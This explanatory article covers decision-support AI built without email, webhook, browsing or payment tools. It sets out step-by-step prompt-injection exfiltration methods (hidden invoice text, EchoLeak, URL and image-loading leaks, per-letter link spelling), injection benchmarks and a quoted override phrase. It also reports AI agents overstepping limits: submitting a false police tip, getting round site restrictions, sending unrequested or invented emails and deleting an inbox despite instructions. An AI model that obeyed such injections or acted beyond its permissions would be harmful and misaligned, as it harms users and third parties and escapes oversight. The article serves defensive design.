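# Decision-support AI without messaging, web or payment tools: reasons, costs and tests

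## What is a decision-support AI system, and what does it mean to leave a tool out?

A decision-support system is software that analyses material and recommends what to do, leaving a person to make the decision and carry it out. *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Cabrera, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to the early 1970s, and its examples include a program that compares investments for a company and one that helps a physician choose a treatment. Many newer systems run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can read a stack of documents and write a reasoned recommendation. The same model can also send emails, open web pages and issue refunds if the software around it provides tools for doing so. Some builders of decision-support systems leave these tools out on purpose, partly to defend against attackers and partly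 because ordinary mistakes do less harm when a person must decide whether to act on the advice. This makes the system less useful, since somebody then has to do by hand what the software could have done.

### Advising and acting

*Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) uses the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of decision-making. People notice a problem and gather information in the "intelligence" phase, set criteria and work out alternatives in the "design" phase, and pick an alternative in the "choice" phase. A language model can help in all three, including choice, where it can compare the options against the criteria, but the person makes the final decision. The step after choice, which Simon's phases don't cover, matters just as much for the question of tools, because somebody or something has to send the letter or release the money.

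A tool is a function outside a language model, such as "send email", that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses and calls tools to work on a task. Whether an agent carries out decisions or only supports them depends on which tools it has. Many agents carry out decisions, but an agent that only looks things up can still be a decision-support system, even though it may run twenty searches before it recommends anything.

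Calling a product "decision support" does not establish that it only recommends. Cabrera and colleagues note that developers can program a decision-support system to decide on its own, although recommending is the more common use. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations on the n8n workflow platform, found that designers mostly connect the model's output to external actions and seldom include an explicit human review in between, although the workflow files cannot prove how independently the model decides on real inputs. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a literature review, found a similar pattern in one narrow field. Researchers mostly had models classify or screen material and used the output as a result, and they rarely asked for alternatives or explanations to help them decide. Neither sample covers business software at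 large, but both suggest that builders have to choose to make a system that only recommends.

A hypothetical company receives a few hundred supplier invoices a month. Its invoice adviser, a language-model system, reads the contracts, invoices and correspondence with suppliers, and recommends which invoices to pay, query or hold. A clerk in the accounts department reads the recommendation and decides. If the clerk decides to pay, they do so through the bank's website, because the adviser has no login for it.

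### How a tool call works

A language model produces text, which cannot make a payment by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange between model and software into five steps, which go as follows when the clerk asks the adviser whether to pay invoice 4471.

1. The software sends the model the clerk's question together with a list of the tools on offer. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's service writes these entries into the prompt, so the model receives its list of tools as more text to read.
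2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool ("read_invoice", say) and the inputs ("4471"). Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
3. The software inspects the request, checks that it is valid and runs the function. The teaching material in Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* stresses this division of labour, in which the model selects and the application executes.
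4. The software sends the result back to the model, usually as text and tagged with the identifier of the request it answers. If the function failed, an error message can go back in its place, and the model can then report the failure to the clerk, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes.
5. The model writes its answer, or it requests another tool. To judge invoice 4471 it will probably want the contract, to compare the price billed with the price agreed, and the loop goes round again.

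A model can describe sending an email, but it needs a tool to send one. A builder can therefore intervene after the model requests the tool and before the request is carried out.

Some tools, however, run outside the builder's own program. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers once the builder enables them in the request, and a single request may trigger several searches before an answer comes back. A builder could therefore check the application's code, find nothing in it that accesses the web, and still have a system that searches the web.

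### What the builder leaves out, and what stays

The exclusions cover four classes of tool.

*Email and other messaging* covers email, workplace chat and text messages. An "email tool" is usually a set of several tools. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of models on Microsoft Outlook tasks, gives the model tools that list, search and get messages, and others that create, update, delete and send them. A builder can keep the tools that read messages and leave out the rest. The *EmailBench* tools also manage mailbox rules, which are a less obvious risk than sending, because a rule that forwards incoming mail would also carry data out of the company.

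*Webhooks* are web addresses that trigger an action in another system when software sends data to them. A company might have one that marks an invoice as approved in its accounting system, so that the invoice is paid in the next payment run. A tool that calls webhooks can therefore do whatever the receiving system does in response, which may be much more than you would guess from the tool's name.

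*Web browsing* covers search, retrieving a page and controlling a browser. It can send data out, although people often class it with reading. Each page request goes to somebody else's server, and the model can write data into the address it requests. A model that controls a browser can also fill in forms.

*Payments* covers transfers, card charges and refunds. OpenAI gives fetching the weather and issuing refunds for lost orders as examples of what a tool might do.

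Every one of these is an outbound channel, meaning any route by which data or instructions can leave the system, whether or not anyone built it for sending. The tools that typically stay work on material the company has already supplied. In the invoice adviser the split looks like this:

| Task | Does the adviser have a tool for it? | Who does it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contracts, invoices and letters that staff have loaded | Yes | |
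| Search an internal index of those records | Yes | |
| Calculate totals, discounts and due dates | Yes, arithmetic only | |
| Draft a reply to a supplier | Yes, as text on the clerk's screen | |
| Send an email or chat message | No | The clerk, from an ordinary mail program |
| Call a webhook | No | The clerk, by updating the accounting system |
| Search the web or open a page | No | The clerk, in a browser |
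| Make or refund a payment | No | The clerk, on the bank's website |

The calculator does arithmetic and runs no other code, because a tool that runs arbitrary programs could make its own network connections. The adviser shows its drafts on the screen and does not save them in the company's mail system, where one click would send them.

### Telling, refusing and not providing

A capability restriction is any limit on which tools, data or network connections an AI system can use. An exclusion is a capability restriction that leaves a tool out of the system, whatever the task. People often mistake two weaker measures for exclusions.

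The weakest method is an instruction. The builder leaves the email tool in the list and writes in the prompt that the model must not misuse it. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents in simulated workspaces, includes a prompt of this type. The prompt tells the model to treat the content of emails and documents as data, not instructions, and to be especially suspicious of requests to send data to external addresses. The rule is sensible, but the model can still send email, so the protection depends on the model following the rule every time. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, that instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows.

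Refusing calls is stronger because the software enforces it. The model can still see the tool and request it, but a check rejects some or all of the requests. In Claude Code, for instance, a rule can block shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) that begin with the command for deleting files, while allowing other shell commands. Anthropic warns that such a rule catches the form of a command that the model usually writes, but misses the same program run in a different form. OpenAI lets developers keep the full list of tools in the prompt and use a setting to restrict calls to a subset or to none. It says this reduces processing costs when the list stays the same from one request to the next.

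Leaving a tool out means that the model never receives the tool's description and that the software has nothing to run if the model requests the tool anyway. A Claude Code rule that names a whole tool, with no pattern attached, meets the first condition by removing the tool from the model's context. OpenAI's sample code illustrates the second. It compares the name in each request with the functions it supports, including "send_email", and raises an error for any other name. If a builder deleted the email tool's description but left the "send_email" branch in the code, the tool would be hidden but not removed. Even complete removal affects only that tool, so if a general-purpose shell remains, the model can still reach the web through it.

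In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude Code, the "allowed tools" list approves the tools on it in advance. Tools missing from the list remain available, so to hide a built-in tool entirely, the builder has to name it in a separate list of disallowed tools.

Conditional exposure is a middle option between refusing the use of a tool and never providing it. The tool is available only at the step where the task needs it and a trusted check has authorised it. One n8n workflow in the 2026 study has a related design. It sends the model's text to a person by Slack or email, and the next step depends on whether that person approves the request, rejects it or lets it time out.

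### Four ideas from computer security

In **prompt injection**, someone places instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A supplier could do the same to the invoice adviser with a line of white text on a white page. The weakness comes from the tool-call loop, which passes both the clerk's question and the supplier's letter to the model as text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the usual defences as attempts to overlay a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. SQL injection is an older attack that inserts commands into a database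 query. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's view that prompt injection may never be completely fixed in the way SQL injection was. Testers report the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's aim. They also need to report task completion, the share of legitimate tasks that the system finishes correctly, because a system that did nothing would resist every attack.

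**Exfiltration** is moving private data out to someone who should not have it. Suppose the hidden line on the invoice is an instruction to look up the prices agreed with a rival supplier and email them to an outside address. An adviser with search and email tools could do both, but without an outbound channel it could find the prices and not send them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this arrangement "confinement", in which a borrowed program gets access to data while the system ensures that the program cannot release it.

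**Least privilege** is the principle that a component should hold only the authority its task requires. It is one of eight design principles in the same 1975 paper, on a page that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. The adviser's job ends with a recommendation, so it doesn't need a payment tool. Whether it needs web browsing is less clear, because the principle does not determine how broadly to define the job. If the job includes checking that a new supplier exists, it arguably includes looking at the company register.

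Another principle on that page, "fail-safe defaults", applies to writing the list of tools. Saltzer and Schroeder advised denying access unless it has been permitted. A mistake in a list of permitted tools tends to withhold a tool, which a user soon complains about, while a mistake in a list of prohibited tools tends to let one through, which nobody may notice.

A **confused deputy** is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given a compiler (a program that translates code) permission to write files in the compiler's own directory to store usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them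 named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy found no faulty line in the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the company added the extra permission. He thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user but no way to specify which to use for a given file. He proposed "capabilities", unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would write the debugging output using a token the user supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

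An invoice adviser with a payment tool would be in the compiler's position. It would hold the company's authority to pay, but much of its input would come from suppliers, who have no such authority. The NCSC applies Hardy's term, advising builders to view prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not carry over to language models, because the model cannot reliably distinguish the clerk's wishes from a supplier's. Leaving out the payment tool removes the authority without fixing the confusion, so a forged letter can still mislead the adviser about an invoice, but the adviser cannot pay it.

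## How could an attacker use the email, web or payment tools?

An attacker can misuse the invoice adviser without breaking into the company. The adviser is built to read invoices, so the attacker only has to send one with instructions hidden in it. What the attacker can gain depends on which tools the model can then call.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The builder's rules, the clerk's question and the supplier's letter all reach the model as a single sequence of text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they will do so whoever wrote the instructions. Their behaviour also varies between runs, so a warning in the prompt that works once can fail the next time.

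Builders can label text by its origin. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, suggest wrapping outside material in tags and telling the model never to carry out commands inside them. Developers also train models to resist injections. Both measures make the model less likely to obey the supplier's letter, but the tags are themselves text, and the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that has to respect them. A database program can check that its input fits a fixed format, but Reddy and Gujral note that natural language is too flexible for such a check.

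Filters that scan documents before the model reads them cannot simply block all requests, because honest business letters are full of them, such as "please pay into the account below". A filter has to guess whether a request is meant for a person or for the model, and attackers can word theirs to mislead it. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that no detector catches every injection, and describes fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses the Gemini assistant can open. Attackers' wording is also improving. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, warns of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

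### From a poisoned invoice to a theft

Suppose the company had given its adviser a tool that sends email. An attack could then run as follows.

1. The attacker sends an invoice containing hidden instructions. Staff load it into the system as they would any other file.
2. The document sits in the index until the clerk asks a question that brings it up. The attacker can improve the odds by filling it with passages on subjects that staff are likely to ask about. A short account of one real attack by Willison (2025) describes an email made up of several such passages, each introduced as a complete guide to some office procedure and each followed by the same instructions.
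3. The model reads the document and treats the hidden instructions as part of its task.
4. The model calls the search tool to find the prices agreed with a rival supplier. The clerk is entitled to see those prices, so the software has no reason to reject the request.
5. The model calls the email tool, with the prices in the message and the attacker's address as the recipient. The request is valid, and the software sends the message.
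6. The model writes the recommendation the clerk asked for. If the hidden instructions told it not to mention the poisoned document, the clerk sees an ordinary answer.

The adviser might make each of these calls on a normal working day, so the attack is hard to spot from the calls alone. Filters are meant to block the document before it reaches the model, and training makes the model less likely to obey it. If both fail, leaving out the email tool still prevents this theft.

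### What each tool gives the attacker

An attacker can use an email tool to send data through the company's own mail system to an address they choose. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that helps someone manage their inbox. A spam message contains instructions for the bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attacker could also use the tool to send phishing messages to the user's friends, who would have more reason to trust an email from the user than one from a stranger.

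Restricting who an agent can email does not always stop an attacker from stealing data. Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reported in May 2026 that those messages could include images stored on outside websites. When the user opened such a message, the mail program requested the image from the attacker's site, and the request could carry links that let the attacker download the user's files without a password.

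A webhook can send the same data to a server, which records it or acts on it without a human recipient who might report something strange. Google's programming agent Antigravity restricted its browser to a list of approved sites, but the default list included a public service that gives anyone a web address and logs whatever arrives there. In November 2025 security researchers showed that a poisoned web page could make the agent send a user's cloud-computing credentials to such an address. In January 2026 researchers used a similar gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, so the researchers had it upload files there under an attacker's account.

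A builder could let the AI call only the company's own webhooks. This would keep the data inside the company, but the attacker could still get a false invoice paid by using the webhook that marks invoices as approved.

An attacker can use a web tool to leak data through the addresses it requests. Willison describes a September 2025 demonstration against Notion, a workspace program. A PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for Notion's agent to read a client list, join the names and revenues into one string and add it to the end of a web address. The agent then passed the address to its search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms.

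Anthropic had tried to prevent this in the Claude chat product. Its page-retrieval tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so the model could not compose an address containing private data. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way round the rule, because the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and had the model spell out the user's name by following them. Each link the model opened revealed one letter to the server, so the model could leak data without composing an address. The attack recovered the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

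With a payment tool, an attacker can steal money directly, without stealing data first. The attacker could use hidden instructions to claim that an invoice has already passed review, or to replace a supplier's bank account with their own, and the adviser would send the money. There is less public evidence for this kind of attack, since the demonstrations above all concern data. In September 2025 The Economist quoted Willison as saying, "we’ve not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this".

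### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker can easily steal data from a system that has all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give the system instructions, or no way to get the data out.

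The invoice adviser needs both the company's private contracts and the suppliers' untrusted letters. That leaves external communication, which Willison considers generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI took this approach in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests and began to roll out widely in June 2026. OpenAI warns that injections can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Willison counts a request to load an image as external communication, as well as a link that the model offers for the user to click.

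Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025, crediting Willison's trifecta and an earlier rule for Google's Chromium browser. It applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

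Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or approving a payment. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision through a person's approval or another reliable check. Email-Bot could read only messages from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or have a person check each draft before it goes out.

The trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two classify the webhook that approves invoices differently. An adviser with this webhook and no other outbound channel would not complete the trifecta, because the webhook sends nothing to an outsider. An attacker could still use a poisoned letter to get a false invoice paid through it. Under the Rule of Two, approving an invoice counts as changing state, so the adviser would have all three properties and a person would have to confirm each approval. Willison (2025) concedes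 in *New prompt injection papers* that his trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomes Meta's addition.

Critics object that an agent with only two of the three properties can still cause harm. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state can delete files or send abusive messages without access to private data. Meta replies that the access property covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without it can change only things that matter little, such as files in a test environment. Meta also presents the rule as protection against the worst results of injection, and says that builders still need least privilege and other defences.

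This answers the objection if builders correctly identify which systems are sensitive. A new mail account with an empty inbox holds no private data, and a builder might well give it to an agent that reads letters from strangers. An attacker could still use the account to tell the company's customers to pay into a different bank account. The account is sensitive because people will believe emails sent from it, and the rule does not help a builder notice that.

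The other pairs leave different risks. A system that reads untrusted text and private data but cannot act can still give advice that an attacker has shaped. One that reads only trusted material can still make mistakes with its tools, and Meta says its rule does not address agent mistakes.

### EchoLeak: theft from an assistant that could not send email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. It could not send email on its own, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single incoming email could make it leak company data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral reconstruct how it worked.

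The researchers worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injections. When an employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message, the email contained instructions to put the most sensitive details Copilot could find into a web address and include that address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed links written in another notation, which puts the address separately, below the text.

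The employee would still have had to click the link. To avoid this, the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, so that the employee's program would load it automatically when displaying the answer. Microsoft allowed images to load only from listed sites, and the attacker's site was not listed. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. That service requested the attacker's address, and the stolen data arrived in the attacker's server log without the employee clicking anything.

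The theft depended on Copilot displaying images in its answers, a feature few people would think to list among its tools. The invoice adviser shows its drafts on the clerk's screen, so it would be vulnerable to the same attack if that screen loaded images from the internet.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to act. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip embedded images and links in the alternative notation from incoming external material. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* adds that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. These measures close routes into and out of the system, but the model still cannot tell whose instructions it is reading. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route the data took out.

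Blocking a route for stolen data can fail because of a simple oversight. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, restricted the sites from which its AI agent's answers could load images. In September 2025 Willison reported that the list of allowed sites still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data through an image request.

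Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that EchoLeak was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that needs no action by the victim. EchoLeak shows that theft was possible in a widely used product, though Microsoft said that no customers were affected. The method was not entirely new, since Willison had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products.

### How often injections succeed

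In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (March 2026) tested four models on working tools instead of the simplified imitations common in earlier tests. Their test environment, GrantBox, gave each model 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud servers, databases, files and email. They used a language model to write 100 legitimate requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason attached. They paired each legitimate request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, giving 500 attack cases for each model in each of two modes. In one mode the model chose its next tool after seeing the last result, and in the other it wrote a full plan before it started.

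| Model | Attack success, choosing step by step | Attack success, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

Data theft made up 36% of the malicious requests. With GPT-5, it succeeded in about 91% of cases when the model worked step by step and 72% when it worked from a plan. Zhang and colleagues think a plan helps because the model can keep to it instead of following an injected instruction, although DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse with one. They also suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they are better at following complex instructions. Results from four models are weak evidence for that, and the newest results suggest the opposite.

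Those results come mostly from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Bruce Schneier, 2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which uses a test from Gray Swan. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) reports a separate browser test from the same card. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the figure OpenAI reported in October for injections in outside content. Gray Swan has since launched a tracker with its own independently funded tests.

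| Reported by | Model | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Schneier | Muse Spark (Meta) | 15 | 16.5% |
| Schneier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.1% |
| Schneier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5, browser | Not given | 0% in 129 scenarios |
| Cross | GPT-6 Sol | Not given | About 2.9%, from 97.13% resisted |
| iAfrica | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
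| iAfrica | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 15 | 94.3% |

Part of the gap between GrantBox's 90% and Opus 5's 2% is probably real progress. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and developers have since trained their models much more heavily to resist injection. But the progress is uneven. In the late-2026 tracker, injections succeeded in nearly every case against Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model that companies can run on their own machines. A company that builds its adviser on such a model cannot assume it will resist injection as well as the best closed models do.

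The rest of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Zhang and colleagues tested models with no defences switched on, whereas developers sometimes test a whole product with its safeguards. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three Claude models in Claude Code, using a mode in which software vets the agent's actions. None succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that the vetting could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of running a project's tests.

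The attacks differ as well. GrantBox counted minor harms, such as marking unfinished tasks as done, which models were less likely to treat as suspicious than orders to destroy a database. VentureBeat compared what developers published in the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested injections in four settings, with repeated attempts. OpenAI had tested one setting with known attacks and given a single score, while Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, which therefore no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

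Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within fifteen. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 0.38). The lower measured figure suggests that attacks fail in some scenarios however often the attacker tries, but succeed within a few attempts in others. A supplier who sends an invoice every month could try an attack in each one and would find out whether repeated attempts work.

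Attacks tailored to a particular defence can succeed much more often than a fixed set of attacks. Willison summarises an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who tested 12 published defences against injection and related attacks. The original reports on most of these defences gave attack success rates near zero. When the researchers let attackers adapt their methods to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, and people in a prize competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in the answer, claims a similar pattern for newer models. Its *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, including analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and the company claims higher attack success rates against leading models than other tests have found.

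Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Willison (2026) reached a similar judgement in June after some 6,000 attacks on one assistant had failed. He accepted that training had made injection much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Even when each company is unlikely to be harmed, an attacker can target many at once. If the same poisoned invoice goes to a thousand companies and 1% of the attempts succeed, ten of those companies lose data or money.

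## Why withhold these tools when there is no attacker?

Even if every supplier is honest and the company never meets a prompt injection, it has reasons to leave these tools out of the invoice adviser. The model may go beyond what the clerk asked for and send a message or payment that the company may be unable to get back. It may then be hard to say who was responsible, because no person decided to send it.

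### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic had the model inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages, one of which had the tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

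Anthropic described the incident on 9 October in a report on Claude's unintended actions on live websites. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms in general, according to the report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A false tip to murder investigators is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

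Models can make such mistakes even when the prompt is clear. In another case in the report, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Search Engine Journal also describes an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Stricter wording would probably not have prevented either mistake, since the models were wrong about which page they were on or what a button would do. Without a tool for submitting forms, they could not have made these mistakes.

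The Indian Express called the model that sent the tip a "rogue AI". Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says this reading may change. The blank contact fields fit that reading. Claude's intent made little difference to the police, because the form sent them the invented tip either way.

Anthropic calls most of what it found "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In several cases, Claude models got past limits on what they were supposed to reach or do online. In an earlier assessment of incidents that included a test environment wrongly connected to the internet, Anthropic identified a related trait it called "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

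Many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which are common in office work. A clerk might ask the adviser to check an invoice against a contract that nobody has loaded. With only its reading tools, the adviser can report that the contract is missing. If it also had an email tool, it could ask the supplier for a copy, and the supplier would learn that the company can't find its own contract.

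### How long discovery took, and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. It had started reviewing old transcripts in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They found it in the website's records. The police department's spam filter had caught it, so it was never forwarded to investigators. Officials did not explain why the filter had caught it.

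A clerk who works with the adviser every day might notice a stray message sooner than Anthropic noticed one form in the records of an automated test. But the clerk would have to check what the adviser sent as well as what it recommended.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) cites the police as saying that Anthropic immediately ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Its wider changes mostly restricted capabilities. Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Previously, it had cut access only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the report as saying that the company no longer runs some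 public evaluations, and has moved others offline or rebuilt them so that they do not reach live sites. The company also changed some of its internet tools, including the one that fetches web pages, to "heavily restrict what the model can do with them".

Anthropic has also built software that detects and blocks these behaviours. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the software stopped all the disclosed cases in Anthropic's tests. This is weak evidence, because the developers already knew the cases. The company is also repairing or removing training exercises that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. It is extending its alignment training, which had concentrated on coding, to web search and computer use, but says such training may not be enough alone.

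The report announced no change to web access in the products Anthropic sells. A builder who uses Claude for an invoice adviser therefore cannot assume that the new limits apply to the adviser, and has to set their own.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and nothing published so far contradicts that. The report lists cases Anthropic found in its own transcripts but gives no overall rate, so it does not show how often a model exceeds its instructions.

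### Unrequested emails and a deleted inbox

Similar behaviour has occurred with email. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Press coverage such as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) concentrated on the findings about misuse. The report also described rare instances in which Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without authorisation to complete a task. For example, according to the model's system card, when testers asked it to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes made up the email and sent it.

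The same month, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described on X how an agent had deleted her emails. She was using OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model broad permissions on its owner's computer. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she confirmed, but it began deleting anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

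Yue had tried the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. By her account, the real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory, and her instruction to wait was lost. In the Philadelphia case, the instruction was never written, and in the repeated form submissions, the model had the instruction but misjudged the page. A builder would need a different remedy for each case, but leaving out the tool that deletes or submits works for all three because it does not depend on the model having the right instruction or understanding it.

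A web tool can also leak private material without anyone intending it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* (2026) summarises six reports that OpenAI published in September. In one incident, a model uploaded a photo from its task to the internet without the user's permission so that it could use an outside image-search service. In another, agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open one another's files, so they put the workbook on a public service to share it. Nobody was trying to steal the photo or the workbook, but both ended up on a server outside the user's control. OpenAI says these are individual cases and do not measure how often its models behave this way.

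### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

These incidents show that models sometimes overreach, but not how often. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured one form of overreach in June with ToolPrivBench, which tests whether an agent picks a broader tool when one with less authority would do. In their example, an agent can answer a question about a calendar with a tool that only reads the calendar or with one that opens the whole workspace, including unrelated emails and files.

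The test has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including business, healthcare and databases. In each scenario, the model gets a task and six simulated tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege. Any of the six can complete the task, so the model doesn't need the high-privilege ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 (also one of the models tested) checked that each tool was sufficient. Two human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which a low-privilege tool could not complete the task or the difference in privilege was unclear.

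The low-privilege tools also fail at first, with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. The model has up to five turns to retry the same tool, try another low-privilege tool, or move to a powerful one. A case counts as over-privileged if the model uses a powerful tool before trying every low-privilege tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The table shows rates for six of the eleven models on business tasks, including finance, and on scenarios where the powerful tools skipped a validation or approval step.

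| Model | Over-privileged, business tasks | Over-privileged, where the tool skipped a check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.2% | 21.6% |
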